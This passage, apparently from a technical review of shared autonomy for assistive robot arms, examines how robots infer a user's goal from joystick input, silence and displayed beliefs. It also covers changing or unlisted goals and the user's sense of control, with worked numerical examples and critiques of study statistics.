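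Belsare and colleagues provide good evidence that users steer differently when they can see the robot's belief. Their robot inferred users' goals more accurately with a display than without one. It used the same inference method in both cases, so the improvement had to come from the users' steering. The improvement can't be a result of users giving in to the robot's guesses, because the experimenters had set the goals in advance and giving in to a wrong guess would have reduced accuracy.

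### Scaling effort by the displayed belief

Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, changed the user model to allow for this. In their standard version, a user with goal $g$ who gives input $u$ from position $x$ pays the cost

$$C(u,x,g)=\lVert x+u-g\rVert-\lVert x-g\rVert+\lVert u\rVert$$

The first two terms give the change in distance to the goal, which is negative if the hand gets closer. The last term is the effort of steering. When the robot displays its belief, they multiply the effort by the probability shown for the user's goal:

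$$C_b(u,x,g)=\lVert x+u-g\rVert-\lVert x-g\rVert+b(g)\,\lVert u\rVert$$

A user who sees their own goal at 90% has little reason to steer, because the robot is about to do the work, so effort counts heavily against any input. If they see it at 10%, effort hardly counts and they will steer. The robot then updates its belief by

$$b_{\text{new}}(g)\propto e^{-\beta\,C_b(u,x,g)}\,b(g)$$

This update leaves out the denominator of the noisily rational model, the sum over all the inputs the user could have given, which is intractable for a joystick that moves continuously. As a result, the belief doesn't change when the user gives no input, because the distance stays the same and there is no effort, so the cost is zero for every goal.

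The robot starts with a 60% belief that the user wants the mug, and the table shows its belief after one input at (0,0). $\beta$ stays at 4.65, and the user can press any of the four directions or nothing. The values in the last column are calculated with the denominator restored.

| User's input | Standard cost | Scaled effort, as published | Scaled effort with the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
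| Left | 14% | 6% | 13% |
| Right | 93% | 84% | 92% |
| Forward | 60% | 37% | 58% |
| Nothing | 60% | 60% | 78% |

In the published version, any steering counts as evidence against the displayed goal. "Forward" suits both objects equally, yet it lowers the robot's belief in the mug from 60% to 37%. If the screen had shown the mug at 90%, the same press would have lowered the belief to 18%. A user who wants the mug and keeps pressing forward out of habit could therefore make the robot abandon a correct guess. With the denominator, the belief would fall only from 90% to 84%. A smaller $\beta$ would reduce this effect.

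Hoegerman and colleagues use silence to adjust the robot's share of control, which rises step by step while the user gives no input and falls while they steer. The robot's own command is an average of the directions to the goals, weighted by its belief. If the user lets go when the robot's belief in the right goal is 60%, and the belief stays there, the hand heads for (0.2,4), the weighted average of the two positions, and stops between the fork and the mug. The user, who let go because the robot had the right goal, then has to steer again. To reach the goal without more steering, the robot has to treat the silence as evidence for that goal.

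### What people did when they saw the percentages

Hoegerman and colleagues first tested whether people behave differently when they can see the robot's belief. Online, 25 participants watched a robot arm start to move in five layouts with three coloured objects, one of which was their target. They then chose whether to guide the arm or let it carry on. Each person saw every layout once with the robot's percentages and once without, and they let the arm carry on more often when they could see them (p < 0.005).

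Ten other people steered a real arm to a green cube in three layouts, again with and without the percentages. The robot used hindsight optimization throughout. People gave less input when they could see the percentages (p < 0.005) and strongly preferred having them. The test on the amount of input has 29 degrees of freedom, so it seems to treat the 30 pairs of trials as independent. Each person contributed three of those pairs, so they are not independent, and the p-value probably overstates the evidence.

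The paper concludes that people intervene more when the robot is wrong and let go more when it is right, but its reported results don't separate those cases. They show that people let go more and steer less overall, which could also happen if a display made people more relaxed about everything the robot did. In that case, a lack of input would give the robot no information about the user's goal.

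Hoegerman and colleagues then tested the new update with twelve people on three kitchen tasks. People fetched the salt or pepper and put it back, took a soda can to a mug and back, and laid a spoon or fork beside a plate. They did each task with no display, with a display and the standard update, and with a display and the new update. They gave significantly less input with the new update in all three tasks. The tests of input have 11 degrees of freedom, which is correct for one comparison per person. People also rated the new update higher for control, assistance, prediction and adaptation. The tests of these ratings have 69 degrees of freedom, which implies 72 separate ratings for each question, so the analysis seems to have counted several answers from each person as independent.

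The fall in steering is encouraging, but its cause is unclear. The new method includes both the scaled effort and the rule that gives the robot more control whenever the user lets go, and that rule might well have reduced steering on its own. A comparison that kept the rule and changed only the cost function would have shown how much the new way of interpreting inputs contributed.

### Reading silence

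Suppose the robot shows the mug at 60%, and users let go 80% of the time when the displayed goal is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. (These rates are made up, since nobody has reported them for an assistive arm.) After the user lets go,

$$b(\text{mug})=\frac{0.8\times0.6}{0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4}=\frac{0.48}{0.56}=0.86$$

Now suppose that half of all users aren't paying attention and let go whatever the screen shows. The chance of silence becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5, or 0.9, if the robot is right, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5, or 0.6, if it is wrong. The correct belief is then

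$$b(\text{mug})=\frac{0.9\times0.6}{0.9\times0.6+0.6\times0.4}=\frac{0.54}{0.78}=0.69$$

A robot that ignores inattention expects to be wrong in 14% of such cases and is actually wrong in 31%.

People do let a robot's mistakes pass, even when they have little else to do. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised an arm that put coloured shapes into holes. They could push the arm onto a better course at any time, and expected a bonus for successful trials. The arm was on course to succeed in 25% of trials for some people and 75% for others. One group failed to correct 11% of the arm's mistakes and the other 3%. The paper links the higher figure to the less competent robot, but its other error rates fit the design only if the two groups are swapped, so it is unclear which group missed more. Legible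 motion made no significant difference to how well people judged when to step in, although with ten people per condition the study could easily have missed an effect.

Silence can even mean that the robot is wrong. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied people who trained an animated dog by rewarding it, punishing it or doing nothing. Their model has three numbers: the chance $\varepsilon$ that the trainer misjudges an action, and the chances $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ that the trainer stays silent after judging an action right or wrong. The probability of silence is then

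$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{right})=(1-\varepsilon)\mu^++\varepsilon\mu^-,\qquad P(\text{silence}\mid\text{wrong})=\varepsilon\mu^++(1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

A trainer who often gives treats but rarely scolds might have $\mu^+=0.1$ and $\mu^-=0.9$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, they stay silent after 18% of right actions and 82% of wrong ones. If users of the arm behaved like this, silence would lower the robot's belief that they want the mug from 60% to 25%.

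In the first two studies by Loftin and colleagues, trainers mostly rewarded right actions and ignored wrong ones in 125 of 227 training sessions. They mostly punished wrong actions and ignored right ones in only 6. The recruits included members of dog-training forums. In three later studies with paid online workers, trainers usually responded to both right and wrong actions. Steering a robot arm is different because pushing the stick moves the hand as well as giving feedback. Still, someone who stops pushing along with the robot may have done so because the arm did something they didn't expect. Whether a lack of input means approval or disapproval has to be measured.

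### How the robot can convince itself

Displaying the robot's guess can create a harmful feedback loop. If the user goes along with the guess, the robot treats this as confirmation and displays the guess with more confidence. The user then has even less reason to think an objection is expected.

The loop runs fast if the robot treats every moment of silence as new evidence. With the 80% and 20% rates, three silent steps raise the robot's belief in the mug from 60% to 86%, then 96%, then 99%. Liu and colleagues' robot chooses a movement 30 times a second. At that rate three steps last a tenth of a second, and few people could object that quickly.

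Adding inattention to the model doesn't solve this if the robot assumes a fresh coin toss at each step. Its belief then rises more slowly, to 69%, 77% and 84%, but after ten silent steps it is still at 99%. A person who is talking to a visitor now will probably be talking to them a second from now. If half of users are inattentive for the whole reach, the chance of $n$ silent steps is

$$P(n\mid\text{right})=0.5+0.5\times0.8^n,\qquad P(n\mid\text{wrong})=0.5+0.5\times0.2^n$$

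and the belief in the mug never rises above about 70%. After a few steps, more silence mainly suggests that nobody is watching.

Another way to slow the loop is to give old evidence less weight over time. Gopinath and Argall's inference rule already lets the belief drift back towards even odds when no input arrives. If the robot halved the logarithm of the odds before each update, endless silence at the 80% and 20% rates would raise its belief to 94% instead of certainty, which is still far too high if half the users are inattentive. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, use control theory to analyse assistance as a dynamical system, without first assuming how users will behave. This seems a sensible way to look for such loops before anyone uses the arm.

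The robot's movement adds to the problem. If the robot acts on its growing confidence, the hand moves towards the mug while the user gives no input. If the user wants the fork and objects at the start, the hand travels 4.12 units in all. If they object only when the hand reaches the mug, the hand travels 6.12 units, and by then they can steer to object only if they are in left-right mode. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the robot also has full control for as long as the user gives no input.

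Some users may notice that the robot has the wrong goal and go along with it anyway. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* describes a robot that uses this willingness to guide adaptable people towards a strategy it rates as better, sometimes against their preference. When such a person doesn't correct the robot, that is evidence that they will put up with its choice, but much weaker evidence that they wanted it.

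### Confirmation and cheap correction

The robot can take a user's silence as agreement for steps that the user can easily undo. If it is 69% sure that the user wants the mug, it can start moving towards it, because the user can still redirect it. It should wait for the user to confirm, for example by pressing a button, before it pours hot tea, because that can't easily be undone.

Asking for explicit confirmation avoids most of the trouble with inattention. Suppose attentive users press a confirmation button 90% of the time when the displayed goal is right and 5% of the time, by accident, when it is wrong, while inattentive users never press it. If half the users are inattentive, the overall rates fall to 45% and 2.5%. The ratio is still 18 to 1, so a press raises the robot's belief that the user wants the mug from 60% to 96%, however many users are inattentive. The robot will wait longer,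 since more than half of its prompts go unanswered. It also needs a prompt that people notice, such as Mullen and colleagues' vibrating wristband, and a button that people with limited movement can reach.

For everything short of pouring, the best protection is to make objections easy. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, modelled when a supervisor takes over from a robot. In simplified form, the chance is

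$$P(\text{intervene})=\Phi\big(Q_{\text{own}}-Q_{\text{expected}}-c\big)$$

$Q_{\text{own}}$ is the value of what the person would do, $Q_{\text{expected}}$ is the value of what they expect the robot to do, and $c$ is the effort of intervening. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability.

Suppose the person's own action is better than the robot's by 1 when the robot is wrong and equally good when it is right. If intervening takes no effort ($c=0$), people stay silent 50% of the time when the robot is right and 16% of the time when it is wrong, so silence raises the robot's belief that the person wants the mug from 60% to 83%. Silence raises it to 72% when $c=1$ and to only 64% when $c=2$. This is a problem for assistive robots because the people who find steering hardest gain the most from letting the robot take over, but their silence is the weakest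 evidence that it has the right goal.

Under this model, showing the belief makes silence informative because $Q_{\text{expected}}$ depends on what the person thinks the robot will do. If they can't tell whether the robot is heading for the fork or the mug, they expect the same value either way, so they are equally likely to stay silent whether it is right or wrong.

Korkmaz and Bıyık trained robots on both a supervisor's interventions and the gaps between them. In four simulated tasks, their method matched or beat the alternatives, most of which learned less from the gaps or used hand-written rules for them. But the simulated supervisors intervened according to the model that the learner assumed, and real users won't follow that model exactly.

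*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends the idea to the kind of feedback a person chooses. Someone who switches the robot off has also chosen not to correct it or speak to it, and that choice is evidence about what they want. By the same reasoning, silence is stronger evidence from a user who could have objected with a light tap than from one who would have had to change modes and steer against the arm.

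The robot could also learn what silence means for each user. Loftin and colleagues' algorithm infers a trainer's habits from cases where explicit feedback has already revealed the right action. After each task, once it is clear which object the user wanted, an assistive arm could similarly count how often the user let go while the display was right and how often while it was wrong. It should leave out tasks in which the user may have just accepted what the robot brought, because it would otherwise record that acceptance as agreement.

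### How users adapt their steering

Users might also learn to steer in ways that help the robot understand them, for example by exaggerating a push to the right so that it identifies the mug sooner. There is little evidence for this. Some *ASHA* users said they exaggerated their gaze to correct the robot, and people copied Jonnavittula and Losey's exaggerating robot while it was helping them, but the habit barely carried over to a new layout. Hoegerman and colleagues suggested that people might exaggerate their corrections when they could see a wrong belief, but measured only the amount of input, not its direction.

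People clearly change their steering on purpose. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) had 24 people use arrow keys to steer a fast-moving ball into bubbles on a screen. Each person played three one-minute games. In one, the keys controlled the ball directly. In another, the ball followed an equal blend of the player's command and the computer's. In the last, the computer steered alone and used the key presses only to infer which bubble the player wanted.

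With blending, players mostly gave a rough direction or aimed at clusters of bubbles and left the fine movement to the computer. They changed direction less than with direct control, and least when the computer steered alone. In that version, 10 of the 24 players said they pressed keys more or less at random, and 8 said they gave hardly any input. Key presses there could only show the computer a player's goal, and many didn't. The uninformative presses did no harm in this game, where one bubble was as good as another and players scored highest when the computer steered. But if a user had to choose between a fork and a mug, a robot that treated random presses as noisily rational steering could soon become confident about the wrong object.

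Aronson and Short also set up a robot arm in a public walkway and invited people to pick up one of two cups of candy. The assistance had no information about the cups and pulled the robot's hand towards other places. The 30 participants grasped a cup in 35% of their first four attempts, and when the difficulty stayed the same, they improved slightly with practice (p < 0.03). Several steadied the hand above a cup before lowering it, and one began by moving the stick around to see how the arm responded.

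Neither habit fits the standard user model. A user who pushes right to cancel the robot's pull to the left may only want the hand to stay still, but the robot would count the push as evidence for the mug. It would also count the trial movements at the start as evidence for whichever object the hand happened to move towards. A robot could avoid some of these errors by ignoring the first second or two of input from a new user and by accounting for its own pull when it interprets a push.

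Showing people what the robot has learned can also make their input more useful. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), a robot learning from demonstrations indicated its estimate of the right next action, in one study by looking towards it. This feedback could improve both how well people taught and how well they understood what the robot could do. However, those people had set out to teach. Someone who just wants a drink has less reason to choose inputs that inform the robot, and would probably do so only if it got them the mug sooner.

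## Goals that change mid-task or were never on the list

Even perfectly clear steering identifies the user's goal only if the user keeps the same goal until the task is finished and that goal is on the robot's list. Both assumptions can easily fail at a dinner table. A user reaching for the fork may decide to drink first, and another may want a bowl that isn't on the list.

### Allowing for a change of mind

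Bayes' rule, as used so far, gives every earlier press full weight, because it assumes that the user wanted the same object all along. To allow for changes, the robot adjusts its old belief before it reads each new input:

$$b_{t+1}(g)\propto P(u_t\mid x_t,g)\sum_{g'}P(g\mid g')\,b_t(g')$$

A transition matrix gives, for each pair of goals, the probability $P(g\mid g')$ that a user who had goal $g'$ a step ago now has goal $g$. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses a simple one, in which the user keeps the same goal with probability $\kappa$ and is otherwise equally likely to switch to any of the others.

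Suppose the robot assigns a 99% probability to the user wanting the fork, but the user then decides on the mug and starts pressing "right". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every "right" is nine times as likely from a user who wants the mug as from one who wants the fork, as it was at (0,0). The table shows the probability the robot assigns to the mug.

| Presses since the change | No chance of switching | 5% chance of switching per press |
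|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 8% | 36% |
| 2 | 45% | 84% |
| 3 | 88% | 97% |

After one press, a robot that assumes a fixed goal still calculates a 92% probability that the user wants the fork. Under Gopinath and Argall's blending rule, it would keep helping towards the fork with its maximum share of control, 70%. A robot that allows for the user switching goals would already have reduced its share to 27%.

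Allowing for changes also makes the robot gradually discount earlier evidence. Suppose the user still wants the fork and presses "forward" four times. Those presses provide no evidence about the goal, but the 5% chance of switching lowers the robot's belief in the fork from 99% to 82%. The chance also has to match the robot's update rate. A 5% chance per press may be reasonable, but at 30 updates a second it would imply that users change their minds every two-thirds of a second on average.

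*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (Du, Bowman and Zhang, 2026) uses a transition matrix to steady a vision-language model's guesses about which of five instructions the operator is carrying out. The matrix gives a 90% chance that the instruction stays the same and a 2.5% chance of a change to each of the other four. In one recorded example, the model's top guess switched 24 times without the matrix and twice with it. A higher chance of no change would prevent more of these switches, but the robot would take longer to notice a real change.

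Some current systems still leave out the matrix. The robot in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* chooses among six fixed goals. It smooths its belief, so each observation has less effect, but steady evidence still pushes the belief towards certainty. The 20 participants picked up three items in a set order, so the study didn't test what happens when someone changes their mind partway through a reach.

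### Letting old evidence fade

Gopinath and Argall designed their own inference rule for users whose input keeps stopping, because of fatigue or mode switches for example. They call it field-theoretic inference, after a theory of how activity rises and falls in groups of neurons. The belief changes continuously according to

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}-P^{\top}p\Big]+\lambda\,\sigma(\xi)$$

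where $p$ lists the probabilities of the $n$ goals, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, $P$ is the transition matrix and $\tau$ sets how long the robot remembers. The last term is the effect of the user's input. It raises the goals that the input fits and lowers the rest, judging by whether the hand is heading for a goal, how near it is, and whether the user is turning the hand as the robot would.

When the input stops, the belief drifts back to even odds. If we ignore goal transitions by setting $P$ to the identity matrix, it follows

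$$p(t)=\frac{1}{n}+\Big(p(0)-\frac{1}{n}\Big)e^{-t/\tau}$$

With $\tau=10$, the value Gopinath and Argall used in simulation, a 99% estimated probability that the user wants the fork falls to 68% after 10 time steps without input. After about 16 steps it drops below 60%, and the robot stops helping.

Gopinath and Argall point out that Bayesian updating with a transition matrix can drift to uneven odds instead. If users switched from fork to mug 10% of the time and from mug to fork 5% of the time, the robot's estimate of the chance that the user wants the mug would drift to 67% without any input, and the robot would start moving towards the mug. That estimate would be right if the switching rates were right, but a designer would rarely know them that accurately. When all switches are equally likely, Bayesian updating also fades to even odds, so the two rules differ less than they seem to.

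Their nearly equal accuracy in simulation (87.46% and 87.43%) supports this. The simulated users could change goals every five to eight time steps, in trials that averaged 615 steps. Memory-based prediction, which judges the whole path since the start, reached only 59.15%, probably because much of that path served goals the user had dropped. The accuracy figures leave out the periods without input, so they don't measure the robot's estimates of the user's goal while its old evidence was fading.

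Fading suits a user who has paused to change modes. But if the robot displays its belief, the user's silence may signal agreement, and fading would discard that evidence.

### Why the lag can grow without limit

Aronson and Short analysed what standard shared autonomy is like to control for someone who changes goals. They took the logarithm of each goal's probability, $\ell_t(g)$, which turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. Apart from a normalizing constant, the update becomes

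$$\ell_t(g)=\ell_{t-1}(g)+\log P(u_t\mid x_t,g)$$

Control engineers call this an integrator, because it adds up every past input and never loses any. If the user keeps steering towards the fork, the evidence for it grows without bound. If the user then changes goals, they have to cancel all of that evidence, so the effort needed to redirect the robot is proportional to the effort already spent.

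Aronson and Short propose a leak, which multiplies the old value by a number $k$ between 0 and 1 before each update:

$$\ell_t(g)=k\,\ell_{t-1}(g)+\log P(u_t\mid x_t,g)$$

The table shows how many joystick readings towards the mug the robot needs under each rule before the mug becomes the more likely goal. Each rule starts from even odds and, as before, weights each reading nine to one.

| Readings towards the fork before the change | Fixed goal | Leak with $k=0.9$ | 5% chance of switching |
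|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| 50 | 51 | 7 | 2 |

A robot that reads the joystick 30 times a second takes 50 readings in under two seconds. With the leak, the lag never exceeds seven readings, however long the user steered towards the fork. The chance of switching also limits the lag, because it stops the robot's belief in the fork from rising above 99.3%. Aronson and Short did not test the leak with users.

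A robot that has just disambiguated successfully is especially slow to notice a change of goal, because it has deliberately collected strong evidence for the earlier one. Suppose it brought the hand to (0,3) in left-right mode, and the user pressed "left". That press raises the robot's belief in the fork from 50% to 99.7% and moves the hand to (-1,3). If the user then changes their mind and presses "right", the belief falls only to 99.4%. The hand is in line with the fork, and under the standard user model, someone who wants the fork is equally likely to press "left" or "right" there. The robot has 70% of the control, so it carries the hand forward more than twice as fast as the user moves it right. Even if the robot allowed for a 5% chance that the user had switched goals, its belief would fall only to 90%.

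The robot also has no reason to probe again, because at 99.7% confidence only 0.03 bits of uncertainty remain if the goal can't change. If there is a 5% chance that the goal switches, 0.30 bits remain before the next press, so another probe might be worthwhile. As another remedy, Aronson and Short suggest making the update respond to changes in the user's input, so that a sudden reversal from "left" to "right" would count for more than the new direction alone.

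### Looking for the new goal

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, combine active disambiguation with changing goals. Their robot takes turns with a person who is cooking one of 30 known recipes and may switch to another partway through. It works in three steps:

1. The robot keeps several subsets of the person's past actions that could all belong to one recipe. If a new action leaves none of them consistent with any recipe, it infers that the person has switched.
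2. It then looks for past actions that could still be useful, favouring those that many recipes share. Chopped fruit, for instance, suits both a smoothie and a parfait.
3. It does the steps that most of the remaining recipes have in common. Since nobody may repeat a step, the person is left with the steps that distinguish one recipe from another.

The third step is a rare case in which the same action helps the user and seeks evidence of what the user wants. In the example of the fork and the mug on the table, the robot would do the same by making the forward movement itself and leaving the sideways movement to the user.

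Ghose and colleagues simulated all 870 ordered pairs of recipes. When the simulated person switched recipes, this robot settled on the right one sooner than a robot using Bayesian updating with a transition matrix. It also did better than two active methods that assume a fixed goal, one of them adapted from the information-gathering cars. There is little evidence from real people, since in the only physical test one of the researchers switched from a smoothie to a parfait.

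Cooking steps are also easier to interpret than joystick input. Putting yogurt in a glass instead of the blender rules out a smoothie, but pushing the joystick forward always fits both reaching for the fork and reaching for the mug. The robot took 2 to 5 seconds to plan each action, which is acceptable between cooking steps but too slow for steering.

### Sure of the wrong object

A goal missing from the robot's list can cause a worse error than a change of mind. Suppose a bowl is at (3,0), directly to the right of the hand, and the robot's list contains only the fork and the mug. The user presses "right" three times to reach the bowl. Under the standard user model, the robot then assigns a probability of more than 99.9% to the mug, even though the hand is now two units further right than the mug.

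A user who wanted the mug would press "right" three times in a row less than 5% of the time, and a user who wanted the fork would do so less than once in 100,000 times. Bayes' rule compares the two probabilities and divides by their total, so the mug comes out as more likely even though it also explains the presses poorly. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) makes the general point that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't help here. The robot estimates which goal on its list is correct but doesn't check whether any of them is.

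Steering harder may not help either. Aronson and Short show that if a robot uses hindsight optimization in open space and doesn't blend in the user's command, the hand always heads for the region between the listed goals. For the fork and the mug, that region is the line between them. The user can influence where on the line the hand stops but can never bring it to the bowl.

Active disambiguation can make matters worse. If the missing object is straight ahead, beyond the fork and the mug, the user needs only forward-back mode. But input in that mode wouldn't help the robot tell whether the user wants the fork or the mug, so it switches them to left-right mode. The user has no reason to prefer left or right, but whichever they press, the robot becomes 90% sure that they want one particular object, either the fork or the mug.

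In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), 18 people used a joystick to steer a Kinova arm to an object behind and between two others. In one condition, the robot's list of possible goals contained only the two objects in front. People then took longer and steered more than they did without assistance, and rated their frustration at 5.28 out of 7, compared with 1.61. One participant thought the robot was "stuck in an infinite loop" because it kept alternating between the two listed objects. Users could reach the target only because the robot's share of control never exceeded 80%.

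### Noticing that nothing fits

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, measure how well each goal explains the steering on its own, without comparing it to the others. They treat $\beta$, the reliability parameter in the user model, as something to estimate for each goal:

$$\hat\beta_g=\frac{tk}{2\,\big(c+C_g^{\text{so far}}+C_g^{\text{remaining}}-C_g^{\text{best}}\big)}$$

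Here $t$ is the number of steps, $k$ is the number of dimensions the robot moves in, and $c$ is a constant that keeps the estimate finite. The three costs are the cost of the path so far, the lowest cost of reaching the goal from here, and the lowest cost from the start. Together they measure how far the user has gone out of their way if $g$ is the goal. The robot's share of control is then

$$\alpha=1-\min\big(1,\,1/\hat\beta_{g^*}\big)$$

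where $g^*$ is the most likely goal.

With path length as the cost and $c$ left out, three presses towards the bowl are a detour of 3.35 units for someone who wants the mug. The estimate of $\beta$ is 0.90, so the user keeps full control. A user who does want the mug and presses "right" once and "forward" three times makes a detour of only 0.88 units. The estimate of $\beta$ is then 4.56, and the robot takes 78% of the control.

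Eleven people tried this method with a simulated arm. When the goal was on the list, the method did about as well as ordinary blending. When the goal was missing, people pressed fewer keys (p = 0.0005) and kept closer to the intended path (p = 0.005) than with blending, and did about as well as with no assistance. The robot then learned each missing task from five demonstrations. After that, its help clearly reduced people's effort in pouring, but in a simple reach it saved some key presses and did not make the path more accurate.

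Zurek and colleagues warn that a very noisy user with a listed goal can look like someone with an unlisted one. This is a serious drawback for assistive arms, because someone who often hits the wrong switch on a sip-and-puff device would keep losing the robot's help, although they may need it most. A robot that measured each user's error rate beforehand could avoid some of these cases.

A simpler safeguard would be to add "something else" to the list of goals and assume that a user who wants something else presses every button equally often. If this option starts at 10%, then after the three presses towards the bowl the robot gives a 62% probability that the user wants the mug, which is barely enough for it to start helping under Gopinath and Argall's thresholds.

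### Building the list during the task

Detection stops the robot from getting in the way, but the user then has to do everything. To help with a new object, the robot must add it to its list of goals. Belsare and colleagues did this with a camera on the robot's wrist. One program counts the objects in view, another groups the camera's depth measurements into that many clusters, and the centre of each cluster becomes a candidate goal.

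When people moved two objects, this robot did almost as well as one with a perfect list of goals. It was much faster than the robot with the incomplete list when people reached for the object between two others. In a shelving task where a helper kept adding bottles, it was not significantly faster than a robot with an outdated list, but users rated it as more helpful. The camera supplies only places to reach for, and the researchers still told the robot where objects could go.

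An object's position doesn't show what the user wants to do with it. In *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model uses the scene to list plausible pairs of skills and objects, such as pouring pasta into a pot. The system then queries a model several times about which pair fits the user's recent steering. It offers help only if enough of the answers agree, and acts once the user confirms.

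Thirteen able-bodied people used CASPER on a mobile robot for three multi-step household tasks. They succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 76.4% when steering unaided and 40 to 45% with two older inference methods. They also averaged 219 seconds, compared with 256 unaided. The agreement check reduced wrong predictions, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so the user's confirmation remains important.

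The system in *I See What You Want* doesn't choose from a list of goals. Its model, fine-tuned on 5,500 recorded robot episodes, watches the robot and generates a free-text description of its current action and the purpose behind it. The descriptions of purpose scored 0.82 for similarity to the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match, and no other model scored above 0.56. The score was 0.72 when neither the action nor the purpose had appeared in training. These scores are hard to interpret because "put the apple on the plate" and "put the apple in the basket" are similar sentences but different goals.

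In five tasks with a real robot arm, people steered for 35% less time with the system than with GPT-4o in the same role. But the system gives no reliable measure of its confidence, which a robot needs to decide how much to help and whether to look for more evidence.

Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, keep both a list and probabilities, but rewrite the list as the task goes on. A language model proposes goals many times over, and the robot merges those that mean the same thing. It stops when

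$$1-\frac{f_1}{n}\ge0.95$$

where $n$ is the number of proposals and $f_1$ is the number of goals proposed exactly once. Few one-off proposals suggest that the model has little new to add. Each goal's starting probability reflects how often the model proposed it, and the user's steering then updates it.

Several safeguards limit the harm from a wrong list. No goal's probability can rise above 95%, so two presses, each weighted nine to one, are enough to overturn the leading goal. If the user steers away from every listed goal, the robot stops helping, and this feeds into the language model's next proposals. In the bowl example, this happens on the third press. Even when the robot helps, it has only 10% of the control.

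Twelve people compared this system with CASPER, with unaided steering, and with a system that took spoken goals. On familiar tasks, this system was faster and more successful than the other two kinds of assistance. It was no faster or more successful than unaided steering, but people spent less time at the joystick, and eleven of the twelve preferred it. On new tasks, people had to steer the first attempt themselves, and all succeeded by the third attempt.

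CASPER did much worse in Fu and colleagues' study than in its own, and participants complained that it kept interrupting with wrong guesses. Fu and colleagues ran it with a different language model on a different robot, so we can't tell from the two studies how good it is.

A robot that has the right goal may still be unable to carry it out. Du and colleagues had 12 people do pick-and-place and stacking tasks, half of them under conditions the robot's control model had not been trained for. When the robot's share of control depended mainly on its confidence in its estimate of the goal, people succeeded in 44% of trials, compared with 83% without assistance. When the share also depended on how consistent the robot's planned movements were, they succeeded in 92%. The gain from 83% to 92% is about four trials out of 48, and practice may account for some of it because everyone did the unassisted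 trials first. The drop to 44% is too large to explain by the small number of trials or their order, and better inference of the goal would not have prevented it.

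## Saved effort and the sense of control

Most of the studies so far measured success, speed or effort, with effort usually counted in button presses, mode switches or time spent steering. Users may also care whether they feel that they are moving the arm themselves. Psychologists call this feeling of causing events through one's own actions the sense of agency. Preference is separate from both, because someone can feel less in control and still want the help.

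These measures often conflict. In the grasping study by Javdani and colleagues, people finished faster and steered less with hindsight optimization than with blending, yet they tended to prefer blending. Herlant's participants liked automatic mode switching although it made them no faster. Liu and colleagues' participants steered the arm less but took longer. A robot that moves to learn the user's goal could therefore save effort in a way that users dislike.

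### Less agency as the robot takes more control

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people steer a Kinova arm to a small can. The robot was given the target in advance, so wrong guesses could not affect the results. Each participant made five reaches, with the robot's share of control set to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% in random order, and did not know which level was in use. After each reach, participants rated four statements, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

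Ratings of agency fell on all four statements as the robot's share rose. They were also lower when the hand took a shorter path (the correlation between agency and path length was 0.52). A larger robot share both straightens the path and lowers agency, which could produce this correlation by itself, so the correlation does not mean that a roundabout path makes people feel in charge. Some reaches with a large robot share combined a nearly direct path with an agency rating above neutral, so users don't always have to give up one for the other.

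The participants kept more control than the percentages suggest, because the arm moved only while they pushed the joystick, and they set its speed. Even at 100%, they could stop it by letting go. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, letting go gives the robot full control, so agency might fall further, though nobody has measured this.

Participants compared each of the five reaches with the one before it, in which the robot's share was the same or different, and said which had more assistance. Most could detect a difference of 20 percentage points, but at 10 points most thought the two were equal. A robot could probably adjust its share in small steps without users noticing. Gopinath and Argall's blending rule makes a much larger jump, from 0 to 70% after a single "left" from the user at (0,0).

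In the second part of the study, participants used a dial to set the robot's share of control themselves while grasping a water bottle or lifting a golf ball off a tee. In 54% of the 192 trials, the average setting was at or near 50%, where the dial started, so many people may have left it alone. Settings near 100% were more common (20%) than settings of 0 (5%). Evidently, people who lose some sense of agency don't always want to regain it, at least when the robot has the right target.

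Users don't always want the most efficient setting. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let users tune the assistance by whatever criterion they liked. According to Collier and colleagues, users chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after trying it.

### The angle between command and motion

A robot that is meant to protect the user's sense of agency needs some way to estimate it during a task. Collier and colleagues propose the angle between the user's command $u_h$ and the command $u$ that the arm carries out:

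$$\theta=\operatorname{atan2}\big(\lVert u\times u_h\rVert,\;u\cdot u_h\big)$$

The idea comes from the comparator model in psychology, in which people compare what they expected an action to do with what happened and feel less agency when they notice a mismatch. In the study, reaches with low agency ratings tended to have larger angles.

Suppose the robot has 70% of the control and is 90% sure that the user wants the fork. If the user pushes forward from (0,0), the hand moves 10 degrees to the left of the command. If they push left, it moves 55 degrees away from the command. The mismatch is larger in left-right mode, where blending is also more useful.

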